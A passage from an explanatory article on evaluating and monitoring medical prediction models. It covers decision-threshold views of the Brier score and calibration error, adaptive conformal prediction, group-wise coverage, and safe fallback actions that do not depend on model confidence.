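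$$2\int_f^1 (1-c)\,dc = (1-f)^2,$$

which is her Brier score. The Brier score is therefore the average cost for someone who considers every threshold equally likely.

| Measure | Thresholds it assumes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Only 50% |
| Brier score | All from 0% to 100%, equally |
| Average of −log p | Mostly very close to 0% or 100% |
| Expected calibration error | No set of thresholds fits |

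Our doctor treats patients whose estimated risk is at least 10%, so only a tenth of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds at or below hers. Suppose half of her patients have a true risk of 15% and the other half have a true risk of 70%, and she can choose between two models.

| Model | Gives to patients at 15% | Gives to patients at 70% | Calibration error | Brier penalty | Extra cost per patient |
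|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 70% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.5 |
| B | 15% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0 |

Model A leads her to send home patients whom she should treat, while model B's larger error never changes her decisions. Yet model A scores better on both measures, so a researcher who published a ranking by either one would lead her to choose the worse model.

Schneider and colleagues find similar problems with other tasks. When models predict a number and may abstain, ranking them by squared error amounts to assuming that abstaining is worse than any error, so a model gets no credit for knowing when to abstain. When the task is to pick the few most promising cases from a long list, none of the measures the researchers examined is suitable, because only the cases at the top matter.

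Their test is strict because a measure fails unless it ranks every pair of models in the same order as the decision costs, so a measure that fails may still agree with them most of the time. They propose replacing the standard measures with the average decision cost over thresholds that people consider realistic, and report that in their experiments this average matched the value of actual decisions when the usual measures didn't. Someone still has to decide which thresholds are realistic, but a doctor can probably say that hers is between 5% and 20%, which is much more informative than treating all thresholds alike.

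### Checks that don't rely on the model's word

Hospitals can monitor coverage on new patients as their diagnoses become known. Among 400 patients, prediction sets with 90% coverage should miss about 40 diagnoses, with a standard deviation of 6. If they miss 60, or 15%, coverage has almost certainly fallen. In a group of 40 patients, a 15% miss rate means 6 misses instead of the expected 4, which could easily be chance. Average coverage protects small groups least, yet they need longer monitoring before a fall in coverage becomes clear.

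A program can also adjust its sets as results arrive. In adaptive conformal prediction, it widens the sets after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. With a target miss rate of 10%, it updates the rate αₜ that it uses to set the cut-off by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - \text{miss}_t),$$

where missₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. When αₜ falls below 0, the set contains everything and can't miss. When it rises above 1, the set is empty and always misses. This keeps αₜ between about 0 and 1, so the steps up and down must nearly cancel, and that is possible only if about 10% of cases are misses. With γ = 0.01, the miss rate over 10,000 cases is within about one percentage point of 10%, even if the patients change. This is still an average over time, however, and the program has to learn each outcome soon. MASAI needed two years to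 count its interval cancers.

A hospital can protect particular groups by setting a separate cut-off for each one. If it has 99 held-out patients under 50 and 99 over 50, the ranking argument applies within each group, and both get 90% coverage. The group that is harder to diagnose gets larger sets, which at least shows doctors that the model's predictions are less certain for those patients. The hospital has to choose the groups in advance, and each group needs enough held-out patients. With nine, the cut-off for 90% coverage is the largest of their scores, and with only eight, no cut-off is high enough, so the set has to contain every diagnosis.

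Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) review digital twins in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*. These are computer models that use live data to track a machine or other physical system and help control it. They consider continual validation and change detection necessary parts of a digital twin, because the physical system changes over time. They also criticise the habit of judging a component by its accuracy on stored data rather than by how much it improves decisions.

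Simeone suggests including a safe action among the options, meaning one whose result is acceptable in every state that fits the observation. Its worst result is known, though it won't give the best possible one. For our doctor, treatment leads to a loss of at most 10 whether or not the patient is ill, so she can treat an unfamiliar patient without trusting the model's probability. In other settings a safe action may be hard to find. Slowing down early would have been safe for the car in Tempe, but stopping on a motorway could cause a crash.

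If the model's own uncertainty triggers the safe action, a shared error can leave the model confident, so that the safe action isn't taken. A rule that doesn't depend on the model's confidence avoids this problem. For example, Epic advises disregarding early sepsis scores for patients without a blood count, and staff can see that the test is missing however confident the model is.
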